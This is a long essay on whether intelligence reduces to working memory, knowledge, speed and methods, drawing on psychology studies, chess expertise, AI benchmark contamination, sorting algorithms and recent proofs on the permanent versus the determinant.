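If a larger working memory makes people reason better, enlarging it should raise their reasoning scores. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported this effect in 2008. Their participants watched and listened to a stream of items and had to notice when one matched an item from several steps earlier. The task got harder as they improved. They practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. Their reasoning scores rose more than those of people who had no training, and those who trained longest gained most.

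People who know they have had brain training may try harder on the second test, so a fair comparison needs an active control group that spends the same time on another demanding activity. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of the memory task and another 20 sessions of searching for shapes on a screen. Both groups became much better at what they had practised, but the memory group gained no significant advantage in reasoning. Its scores went down on six of the eight reasoning tests.

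Later reviews agreed. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report that memory training appeared to raise adults' scores on tests only loosely related to the training by 0.12 standard deviations, or about two points on the IQ scale. The effect fell to zero when they counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

This is not strong evidence against a causal link, because the training didn't make people's working memory much bigger. Hagemann and colleagues cite an analysis of 87 studies in which people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised, but by only 0.3 on other tests of working memory. Even if the whole correlation of .72 were causal, a gain of 0.3 in memory would raise reasoning by only about 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points. Some of the 0.3 may also reflect useful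 tricks rather than extra capacity. So the experiments show that this sort of practice doesn't make people reason better, but not what a much larger working memory would do, because nobody has managed to enlarge anyone's working memory that much.

### What pencil and paper can do

A defender of the reduction claim can answer that nobody needs to hold much in mind, because we can write things down. This is right for some tasks. To multiply 3,847 by 6,259 on paper, we start with 9 × 7 = 63, write the 3 and carry the 6. Then 9 × 4 = 36, and the 6 makes 42, so we write the 2 and carry the 4. After sixteen such products and some addition, we get 24,078,373. We never need to think about more than two digits and a carried number. Two twenty-digit numbers would take 400 products, but no step would be harder. Anyone who knows the method could multiply them on paper in an afternoon, though hardly anyone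 could do it in their head.

Interactions are hard to treat this way because no subset of the variables gives the answer, but it can partly be done. Suppose the bakery's customers rate all sixteen combinations of fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. The first two columns of figures below show how many points higher the fresh version of each cake scores than the frozen one.

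| Cake | Chocolate | Carrot | Difference between flavours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, iced | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Rich, plain | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Low-fat, iced | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Low-fat, plain | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Icing increases the difference between flavours by 5 in rich cakes, from 1 to 6, but by only 1 in low-fat cakes, from 3 to 4. Because these increases differ, all four variables interact. The calculation takes fifteen subtractions, each with two numbers. Researchers treat real data in much the same way. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Interpreting a four-way interaction*, for example, breaks one down into a comparison of two three-way interactions. A fifth variable would raise the total to 31 subtractions, which would still take only a few minutes. So someone who can only guess at the answer from the graphs can work it out on paper.

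Reducing several variables to one number loses information. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients, gives the example of speed. Speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number. That number is much easier to hold in mind, but it doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long. Similarly, the final difference of 4 between the two effects of icing shows that the four variables interact, but the baker has to go back to the table to find out which cake to bake.

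The baker can answer any particular question about the cakes by going back, so the limit doesn't put any fact out of reach. A mind that could hold all four variables together might still be better at noticing a pattern that nobody had asked about. The baker could make up for this by searching. If the bakery had recorded 30 variables, there would be 27,405 possible sets of four, and checking them all would take about 411,000 subtractions, or nearly five days at one a second without a break. That seems a reasonable time to spend making up for a limit that no amount of practice has removed. Paper can replace the missing memory, but the search only works for someone who already knows what an interaction is and how to test for one.

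### Trading memory for time

Paper is also a kind of memory, so the baker has partly swapped one kind for another. We can then ask how far extra time can replace memory of any kind, including paper.

In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams (2025) made the first general progress on this question in 50 years. He proved that whatever a Turing machine with several tapes can compute in t steps, such a machine can also compute with only about √(t log t) squares of tape. For a trillion steps, that is about six million squares, ignoring constant factors. The previous best method, from 1975, needed about t / log t squares, or 25 billion for the same computation.

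Williams first cuts the t-step computation into blocks of b steps. During one block the machine can reach only a short stretch of each tape, so the block's result depends on just a few earlier blocks. Those depend on a few blocks before them, and so on, which puts the last block at the top of a tree with about t/b levels. The obvious way to compute the last block's result is to store one result of about b symbols for every level. That takes b × t/b = t squares, so it saves no memory.

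The saving comes from a technique that James Cook and Ian Mertz had found for storing new data in memory that is already full. In a simple case, two squares hold the numbers 7 and 5, which we aren't allowed to lose, and we want to multiply 3 by 4 without any clean space to write them in. We can add 3 to the first square and 4 to the second, and subtract them again later. If we multiply the two squares at each stage, we get 10 × 9 with both added, 10 × 5 with only the 3 added, 7 × 9 with only the 4 added, and 7 × 5 with neither. Then 90 − 50 − 63 + 35 = 12, which is 3 × 4. The old contents cancel out, and both squares end up as they began.

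With a more elaborate version of this trick, all the levels of the tree can share the same b squares. The machine also needs about (t/b) × log b squares to keep its place in the tree. Larger blocks need more shared space but make the tree shorter, and the total space is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

The method saves memory by repeating an enormous amount of work. In the example, we have to produce the 3 twice, once to add it and once to take it away. If the 3 came from a similar calculation, we have to do that calculation twice as well. With 100 levels, we would repeat the work at the bottom 2^100 times, or about 10^30. According to *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026), the running time of Williams's method for a computation of t steps grows roughly as 2 to the power of √(t log t). Leaving aside constant factors, a computation of a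 million steps would then need only about 4,500 squares but more than 10^1,300 steps, far beyond Lloyd's limit of 10^120 for the whole observable universe. When a reader asked whether the theorem revealed anything about using more memory to speed up a computation, Aaronson replied in *Ryan Williams strikes again* that it was about "using less memory to do a computation slower".

The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary computers, which can jump to any place in their memory instead of moving along a tape. Henzinger and colleagues note that OpenAI has since proved a weaker result for those computers, in which t steps need memory of roughly t^(4/5), or about four billion units for a trillion steps.

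The theorem is another result that supports the reduction claim in principle but not in practice. Time can replace most of the memory in any long computation, but someone who runs out of paper would do much better to buy more. The theorem is also about total memory, so it has little bearing on how much a mind must hold at one moment. A Turing machine's head already needs to handle only one symbol at a time, as long as the tape is long enough.

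### Language models with longer contexts and notes

Engineers can enlarge an AI system's memory far more than anyone has enlarged a person's. A language model's context window is the text it can use when producing the next word. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) compares this window to working memory and describes tests that varied the window's size and how widely the facts needed for a task were spread. In three families of tasks, the model failed abruptly once those facts no longer fitted in the window.

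One remedy is a longer window, but the model then has to process everything in it again at each step, including facts it isn't using. Models also tend to do worse as the window fills up, a problem engineers call context rot. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a system that keeps a complete record of what it has done outside the window and searches it with short programs when it needs something. *MemoBrain* (2026) instead condenses or discards earlier steps when the window reaches a set limit. Changes of this sort tripled OpenAI's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

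External notes help a model for the same reason that paper helps a person doing long multiplication, since each step needs only a few of the stored facts. The benefit of notes doesn't show that the model can relate more things in a single step. Context rot suggests that a model can have room for information without being able to use it. A lack of room also doesn't explain why leading models in early 2025 failed nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, since they could take in whole books at once and each puzzle takes up a few pages at most.

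## Accumulated knowledge

How much a person can hold in mind at once depends partly on what they already know. Someone who knows no history and hears the digits 1, 0, 6, 6, 1, 7, 8, 9, 1, 9, 4, 5 has twelve things to remember, while someone who recognises the dates of the Battle of Hastings, the French Revolution and the end of the Second World War has only three. Psychologists call this chunking, which means storing a familiar pattern as a single item. The second person will remember the digits far better, and may look cleverer, even if their working memory is no bigger than the first person's.

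### What chess masters remember

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose their moves. Contrary to his expectations, the masters neither considered more possibilities nor looked further ahead. Good moves simply occurred to them, while weaker players spent their time analysing bad ones. This difference can look like the result of a better kind of mind.

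In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for an explanation of chess skill in players' stored knowledge. They tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On average the master put 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master did worst, with about two pieces to the beginner's three. A better general memory should have helped the master with both kinds of board.

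The players' pauses showed how they had stored the real positions. They put down a few pieces in quick succession, stopped for two seconds or more, and put down a few more. The pieces in each burst usually stood next to each other or defended each other, so Chase and Simon counted each burst as one chunk. The master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average and the beginner's 2.4. Most of the master's chunks were common patterns, such as a chain of pawns or a king protected in the corner. The master also remembered more chunks, nearly eight to the beginner's five, although the theory predicted that everyone would remember about the same number.

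The sample was only three players, and the result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, that would happen about once in 600 times. But the advantage is small. A player rated 400 Elo points higher remembers about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

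The extra piece that masters recall from a random board might reflect a slightly better memory in general. Gobet and Simon think it more likely that a few familiar patterns appear on the board by chance, and that masters notice them because they know so many. Their computer model of a player did this too, recalling random boards better as it learned more patterns from real games.

Chase and Simon's experiment tested only memory for chess positions, but they thought this memory was connected to finding good moves, because a familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that usually work there. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes the same thing in firefighters. An experienced firefighter recognises an ordinary garage fire and knows at once what to do. A novice has to reason it out, and often gets it wrong because he doesn't know which facts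 matter. An onlooker might well call the experienced firefighter the better thinker, even though he reasons less than the novice.

### The student who learned to remember 80 digits

Chess masters have been playing for years by the time a psychologist tests them, so it is hard to know how gifted they were at the start. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, avoided this problem by training a student, SF, whose memory and intelligence were average for his college. A researcher read him random digits at one per second. When he repeated a list correctly, the next one was a digit longer, and when he failed, it was a digit shorter. After more than 250 hours of practice over two years, his span had risen from 7 digits to about 80.

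SF's digit span jumped on the fifth day, a day after he told the researchers that he had reached his limit. He was a keen long-distance runner and had started to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later turned groups that can't be times into ages, so that 896 became a man aged 89.6. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports that before he began using ages, lists with no possible running times cut his span by about 20 per cent, and lists made up entirely of running times raised it by more than 25 per cent. He could still recall only about seven random consonants.

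Turning digits into something meaningful wasn't enough. Another volunteer turned them into dates and times of day, but tried to keep all of these in mind together. She never got beyond four groups, or about 18 digits, and gave up after about 100 hours. SF decided before each list how he would divide it, and attached each group of three or four digits to its place in the plan. As the lists grew, he combined the groups into larger groups, and then combined those. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory still held only three or four items, as it had before he started, and that he had learned to put the rest into long-term memory and find it again.

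Other people can learn to do this. A second runner, DD, learned SF's system and reached 68 digits. The skill does not depend on running. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average spans who learned to recall 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or everyday objects. By the teaching test, then, the tenfold gap in performance clearly came from knowledge and a teachable method. Yet anyone who first met SF after his training and heard him repeat 80 digits would probably have thought he was born with an extraordinary memory.

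### Knowing about baseball

If knowledge can make an average memory look exceptional, it might also make a poor reader look like a good one. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tested 64 American seventh and eighth graders in four groups of 16. Half were good readers and half were poor, and half of each knew a lot about baseball while the other half knew little. They read a 625-word account of part of a game and then acted it out with wooden players on a model field.

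The poor readers who knew baseball did far better than the good readers who didn't, getting an average of 27.5 out of 40 possible moves right, compared with 18.8. The good readers who knew baseball averaged 31.4, and the poor readers who didn't averaged 13.9.

In Recht and Leslie's study, good readers got four or five more moves right than poor readers at both levels of baseball knowledge. Judging by the averages and the spread of the scores, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability when they analysed all their measures together, and people often cite the study as if it made no difference. Reading ability did matter much less than knowing baseball, which was worth about 13 moves.

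Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, got a similar result with a story about soccer and two larger groups of German children, one of 576 and one of 185. They compared children with high and low scores on a test of verbal ability. In the larger group, low scorers who knew soccer remembered more details and drew more correct inferences than high scorers who didn't. Among the fifth-graders, they drew 2.5 of the three inferences the story called for, compared with 1.4 for the high scorers. Verbal ability did help the oldest children notice contradictions in the story.

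There is some dispute about how well Recht and Leslie's original baseball study has held up. Bokhove (2024), in *Primary reading research*, says that it has never had a proper direct replication. A review found 19 studies of baseball and reading, but only one used the same measures as Recht and Leslie, and it tested 45 boys. The original study's groups were also unbalanced, with 13 girls and three boys among the good readers who knew little baseball. Wexler, in *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"*, replies that 13 of the 19 studies shared the same two measures of baseball knowledge, and that experiments on other subjects, such as the Vietnam War, have had the same result.

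The wider evidence suggests that knowledge has a real but smaller effect. *Content knowledge and comprehension* (2025) combined 108 studies of more than 68,000 people and found a correlation of .41 between what people knew and how well they understood what they read or heard, which corresponds to about 17 per cent of the variation in comprehension. *The role of background knowledge in reading comprehension* (Bokhove, Smith, Snow and colleagues, 2021) concluded that knowledge only partly makes up for weak reading.

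Wexler also argues that children who do well on general reading tests tend to know a little about many things, and that this may be a large part of why they do well. If so, some of what Recht and Leslie counted as reading ability was also knowledge, which would support the reduction claim.

### Equal practice and unequal skill

Knowledge may explain why a master plays better than a beginner, but we can still ask why some people become masters much sooner than others. In a survey of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, the players who had reached master level estimated how many hours they had practised to get there. Their estimates ranged from 3,016 to 23,608. At three hours a day, that is less than three years for the quickest player and more than 21 for the slowest.

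Anders Ericsson, who had helped train SF, believed that practice explains most differences in skill and inborn talent very little. He meant deliberate practice, activities specially designed to improve performance, and not just any experience. In 1993 he and two colleagues reported that the best violinists at a music academy had practised alone for an average of more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the weakest group. If Ericsson was right, almost anyone could acquire the knowledge and methods that make an expert, and there would be little need for a separate quality of intelligence.

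*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants in total, to calculate how much of the difference in performance between people could be predicted from their hours of practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) later gave slightly different figures after a correction.

| Field | Share predicted by practice (2014) | Corrected share |
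| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Under 1% | 1% |

Some of the remainder must be measurement error, since few people can accurately recall how many hours they practised as children. But Ericsson's claim fails even after allowing for this. When researchers corrected for unreliable measurements in an earlier analysis of chess and music, practice still predicted only 34 per cent of the differences in chess and 30 per cent in music. In the 2014 analysis, practice predicted less when people logged their hours as they went along (5 per cent) than when they recalled them in an interview (20 per cent). We would expect the opposite if bad memories were hiding a stronger effect, although the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

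Ericsson replied that most of this research hadn't measured deliberate practice. According to Hambrick and colleagues, he rejected 87 of the 88 studies because they didn't meet his criteria. They object that he had previously cited several of the same studies as evidence for his own view, including some he had worked on himself, and that he kept changing his mind about whether a teacher has to design the practice. In a reply to a separate analysis of sports, Ericsson (2016) complained that it had left out two very high correlations, .87 and .92, between athletes' standing and their individual training with a coach. He also said that 9 of the 52 estimates weren't estimates of practice alone.

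He had a point that the content of the hours matters. An hour with a good coach probably teaches more than an hour of hitting balls at a driving range, and many of the studies couldn't tell the two apart. But the two correlations he wanted to include came from comparing international athletes with national ones, and comparisons between groups tend to produce high figures. In the 2014 analysis, practice predicted 26 per cent of the differences in performance in studies that compared groups such as amateurs and professionals, but only 8 per cent in studies that used standardised scores. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, also maintains that practice explains less than half of the differences under a wide range of assumptions about error. A stricter definition of practice would have to raise the figures a great deal for practice to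 account for most of the differences.

Even the share of differences in performance that practice predicts may partly reflect talent. People tend to give up what they do badly, as the psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out, so quick learners may practise more because they are doing well.

Crediting the rest to a separate quality would be a mistake, though, because hours of practice don't measure how much someone learned. The quick master in Buenos Aires may have had better teachers or a bigger working memory than the slow one, and both are consistent with the reduction claim. Still, people who learn at very different rates from similar experience differ in what Chollet's measure of intelligence was meant to capture. Knowledge alone can't explain that difference, because knowledge is what they are acquiring at different rates.

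Knowing a subject also helps less in some fields than in others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting contest on questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The best amateurs had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, yet they forecast more accurately than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. The analysts seldom found out whether their judgements had been right, and people learn little from experience without that feedback.

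### When an AI has already met the answer

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to know what their successes mean. For example, many books and websites give the solution to the twelve-coin puzzle. A model that solves it may have worked out that it should weigh four coins against four, or it may be repeating what it read. A mind that already knows the answer will almost certainly succeed, whatever its methods or built-in design, so its success doesn't show whether it could have solved the puzzle unaided.

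Epoch AI met this problem when it asked models to invent a recent training method and found that two of the newest already contained information about it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested for the problem deliberately by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each question in a popular set of mathematics problems. The model completed the missing text exactly for more than half of them, which would hardly have been possible unless the questions were in its training data. It couldn't complete any from a set compiled after its release.

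One remedy is to change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose there are thirteen coins instead of twelve. Weighing four against four leaves ten possibilities if the balance stays level, and weighing five against five leaves ten if it tips. The two remaining weighings can distinguish only nine, so the puzzle has no solution. A model that counts the possibilities will find this, while one that relies on the familiar answer may confidently describe a procedure that doesn't work. Scattering the chess pieces at random served the same purpose, since it kept the task the same but made the players' knowledge useless.

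In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small changes to the wording of 279 hard mathematics problems so that the usual method of solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and a Google model about 13 points lower. Some of the mistakes came from applying the old method without checking whether it still fitted. But the altered problems often needed harder mathematics as well, so a careful reasoner who had never seen the originals might also have found them more difficult.

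Newly written problems don't need to be altered. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release and asked for full proofs. The best model got about a quarter of the marks and the others less than 5 per cent, although such models were already doing well on older competitions that asked only for a final number. Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that the low scores in March were not enough to conclude that models could recall but not reason.

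By late 2026, recall could no longer plausibly explain everything AI systems did. OpenAI's best model had a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. AI systems were also proving theorems that nobody had proved before, so they couldn't have copied the proofs.

A model that solves a new problem may still have relied heavily on knowledge, as chess masters do. When Chase and Simon showed a master nine positions from published games, he recognised four of them within a second. He placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those four and 79 per cent in the five he didn't recognise, so having seen the whole position before made almost no difference. He already knew the patterns that made up the unfamiliar positions. Likewise, a model can't remember the answer to a new problem, but it can recognise familiar steps and combine them in a new order. If one model solves more new problems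 than another, it may just know more of these steps. To rule that out, a tester would have to train both models on the same text, but the companies that make the leading models rarely disclose their training data.

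## Better methods and software

Two models trained on the same text could differ in how well they used it, because one might have better methods. The advantage of a better method, unlike that of a faster chip, can grow with the size of the problem. On a large enough problem, a fixed increase in speed will not make up for a worse method.

### Why a faster machine can't keep up

Suppose a library wants to put a million cards in alphabetical order. A clerk could search the whole tray for the card that comes first, move it to a new tray, search all million places again for the next one, and so on. That takes a million searches of a million places each, or 10^12 steps. It is much faster to sort the cards into pairs, merge the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Each merge is easy because the next card is always at the front of one of the two piles. Each round handles every card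 once, and twenty rounds are enough because 2^20 is just over a million, so the whole job takes about 2 × 10^7 steps.

For a million cards, merging is therefore about 50,000 times as fast as searching. For a billion cards, searching takes 10^18 steps and merging about 3 × 10^10, so merging is about 33 million times as fast. In general, searching takes on the order of n² steps and merging on the order of n log n, where n is the number of cards. Searching on a machine 50,000 times as fast would take about as long as merging on the original machine for a million cards, but more than 600 times as long for a billion.

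On small problems the better method may not be faster. If setting out piles makes each step of merging take ten times as long, searching is faster for up to about 60 cards. A test of small problems could therefore rate two minds as equal when one would be far behind on large ones. The exchange test has the same weakness, because the extra speed that closes a gap on short puzzles may be far too little on long ones.

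No method that sorts by comparing cards can do much better than merging in the worst case. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k arrangements. Sorting a million cards in unknown order therefore takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merging takes at most 19 million, so a superintelligence that sorted by comparing cards could save less than 3 per cent. It might do better with a method that didn't rely on comparisons. For example, a clerk who knew that the cards were numbered from one to a million could put each one straight into its slot.

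A better growth rate can also make little practical difference. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a recent advance in finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method that didn't rely on chance took about n × α(n) steps, where α(n) grows so slowly that it is at most four for any network anyone could build. Three computer scientists have now found a method that takes about n steps, and they credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem had been open for decades, but a slightly newer computer would provide the same speedup of at most four times.

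### The determinant and the permanent

A good method can help far more with one problem than with another that looks almost the same. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, you choose one number from each row, without using any column twice, and multiply the chosen numbers. You do this for every possible choice and add up the products. The determinant is defined the same way, except that half the products are subtracted.

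For a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the products are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6. The permanent is 4 + 6 = 10 and the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2. A three-by-three table has six products. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) works through the table of the numbers 1 to 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. A 50 × 50 table has about 3 × 10^64 products, so nobody could work out either total by listing them.

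There is a faster way to calculate the determinant, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it. In the small table, we can subtract three times the top row from the bottom row, which leaves 0 and −2 at the bottom. One of the two products is now zero and the other is 1 × −2 = −2, the same determinant as before. In a 50 × 50 table, we can turn every number below the diagonal into zero the same way, which leaves only one product to work out. The whole calculation takes about 4 × 10^4 multiplications.

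The same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2. The best known general method, which Herbert Ryser published in 1963, takes about 50 × 2^50 steps for a 50 × 50 table, or more than 5 × 10^16. At a billion steps a second, the determinant takes 1/25,000 of a second and the permanent takes about 21 months. Adding one row and column increases the work for the determinant by about 6 per cent and doubles it for the permanent.

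The permanent is also useful for counting assignments. Suppose there are 50 jobs and 50 people, and a table has a 1 wherever a person can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to fill every job with a different person. If a manager could calculate determinants instantly but struggled with this count, the reason would be the difficulty of the problem rather than the lack of some special talent, since anyone else using the known methods would struggle too.

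### What the proofs of VP ≠ VNP rule out

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that, using only addition and multiplication, the permanent cannot be computed as efficiently as the determinant. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Both proofs have computer-checked versions.

The proofs are about circuits, which are fixed plans for adding and multiplying the numbers in a table and any constants. A circuit's size is the number of operations in it. VP is roughly the class of formulas with circuits of polynomial size, meaning that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n^10. The determinant is in VP. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent, and the proofs show that the permanent isn't in VP.

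Anthropic proved that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is some positive constant. This equals n to the power of c × (log n)^(1/3), so the power keeps rising, but very slowly. As n goes from 50 to a million, (log n)^(1/3) only goes from about 1.6 to 2.4. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs show that no method of this type can keep the work within a fixed power of n as tables get larger. But if c were 1, Anthropic's bound for a 50 × 50 table, which has 2,500 numbers in it, would be fewer than 500 operations, so the proofs don't show that this particular permanent is hard to calculate.

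The work required by the best known method grows roughly as 2^n, far above this bound, so a much better circuit might still exist. A computer also isn't restricted to adding and multiplying. As Gil explains, it can manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, and nobody has proved that this wouldn't help, although it isn't clear how it would. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), a circuit also has to work for any numbers, while a program for the jobs problem has to handle only 0 and 1. The proofs also cover only exact answers. More than twenty years ago, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that uses random choices to approximate the permanent of any table without negative numbers.

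However, the shortcut can't be applied to permanents by turning each table into a somewhat larger one whose determinant equals the permanent of the original. Aaronson points out that, if the entries of the new table are simple sums of the old ones, its size would have to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

If the only way to be cleverer at a task is to use fewer additions and multiplications, a proof that a certain number are unavoidable applies to every mind, including a superintelligence. But people are not very good at guessing where such limits are. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held belief that the time needed for certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. He had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some puzzles are much harder to solve than their solutions are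 to check, from 97 per cent to 95. The new proofs led him to raise it to 96.

### Whether better software can go on for ever

J. Storrs Hall asked whether a mind could become more and more intelligent through better software alone. In the Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, he proposes dividing a program's IQ, which he takes to include its speed, by the number of operations it carries out each second, which gives a figure in "intelligence seconds per operation" (ISPO). If one program needs a tenth as many operations per second as another that is equally intelligent, it has ten times the ISPO.

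Hall then imagines the man in Searle's Chinese Room running, by hand, the program of a superintelligence that keeps improving its own code. The man can be given more cards and files, but he can't work any faster. Hall estimates that the room runs about a quadrillion times slower than real time. If better code could raise ISPO without limit, the room would eventually hold a conversation in real time and then think faster than any person, even with one man still turning over cards. Hall considers this clearly impossible and concludes that ISPO has a maximum.

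The step missing behind "clearly" is easy to supply. The man has to read the question and write the answer, so a question of twenty characters takes at least twenty steps whatever the program is. But this minimum is extremely low, and he could get close to it if he had unlimited files. The room could hold a ready-made answer to every possible question. With 3,000 different characters, there are about 3.5 × 10^69 questions of that length, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. He would use the first character to choose a building, the second to choose a floor, and so on until he reached the answer. So the maximum depends heavily on how much memory a mind has, and ISPO leaves memory out.

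Ratios of IQ scores are also meaningless. A score of 100 means average for one's age, and nobody thinks that a person who scores 140 is 1.4 times as intelligent. It would be better to choose a set of problems, fix the amount of memory, and ask for the smallest number of steps in which any program could solve them all. Some program must achieve this minimum, because the number of steps is a whole number and can't fall forever. Hall's conclusion still holds in this form, but we can't infer from it how close we are to the maximum. We know that merging is within 3 per cent of the best possible way to sort cards by comparison, but nobody has a similar figure for writing a novel or finding a scientific theory. The human brain could be ten times or ten billion times less efficient than the best program.

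Hall also relies on the instinct that every well-defined problem has an optimal algorithm, known or unknown. Manuel Blum had disproved this in 1967 with his speed-up theorem. For some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one, and we can choose in advance how much faster. For example, there is a problem for which any program that takes 2^t steps can be replaced by one that takes at most t, on all but a finite number of inputs. Where the first program needs 2^100 steps, which is about 10^30, the second needs at most 100. The second program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end.

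Most of Hall's argument survives Blum's theorem, because the speed-up is guaranteed only on "all but a finite number of inputs". Each program in the series may start to beat the previous one only on longer and longer inputs, and the improvement on any single input has to stop because no program can take less than one step. A mind with a finite life deals only with inputs up to some length, so there is a best program for all the problems that anyone will ever face, even though there may be none for problems of every length. Blum also constructed his problems specially for the proof, and he later showed that when the speed-up is large enough, no mechanical procedure can find the faster programs.

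Marcus Hutter found something close to the opposite of Blum's result. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), he described a single program that is nearly as fast as any other on every problem that can be stated exactly. It spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for ones that show some program solves the problem correctly within a certain time. It spends another tenth working out which of the programs found so far will finish soonest, and the remaining 80 per cent running that program. It takes at most about five times as long as the best program, plus the time needed to work out the time limits, plus a constant. The guarantee covers only programs that have such a proof, so it doesn't contradict Blum's theorem.

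The constant makes the program useless because, although it doesn't depend on the length of the input, it doubles with every extra bit in the proof that the search has to find. A proof of only 1,000 bits means about 10^301 steps, the same number as in the blind search through programs. A method that fits on a page could in principle bring any mind to within a factor of about five of the best, but in practice almost everything depends on avoiding the search by already having a good method for the problem or a good idea of where to look for one.

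### Where teachable methods end

Anyone can install a better sorting program on a computer, but it is harder to say which of a person's methods a teacher could pass on and which are built into the brain. If both counted as methods, the claim that intelligence is nothing more than speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods would be true by definition.

Our numerals are a clear example of a method that can be taught. Multiplying 3,847 by 6,259 on paper takes 16 small products. Someone using only tally marks would have to draw 24,078,373 strokes, which would take about nine months at one stroke a second. If both numbers had one more digit, the written method would need 25 products, but the tally would need roughly a hundred times as many strokes. The advantage of numerals over tallies therefore grows with the size of the problem, as does the advantage of merging over searching. The historical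 contrast was less extreme, because medieval merchants who wrote Roman numerals did their sums on counting boards. The new numerals spread without any change in people's brains, and eight-year-olds now do sums that would once have required a specialist.

The rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century is a harder case. Each generation has answered more questions correctly than the one before, but the average score stays around 100 because test publishers regularly reset it. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013. In the Netherlands, young men who took the same test of visual puzzles for military service gained about 20 points in thirty years.

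Genes can't have changed that quickly. Flynn thought people had learned to sort things into abstract categories and take hypothetical questions seriously, a habit he called putting on "scientific spectacles". Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives more marks for saying both are mammals. In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told peasants in Central Asia that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. One answered that he didn't know, because he had never seen German villages. There was probably nothing wrong with his reasoning, but he was unwilling to reason from a statement he couldn't check.

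Flynn's explanation fits the pattern of the gains. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but only about four on vocabulary and two on arithmetic. A general improvement in the brain ought to have raised all three. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that the gains in several countries didn't seem to come from whatever makes some people score higher than others in the same generation.

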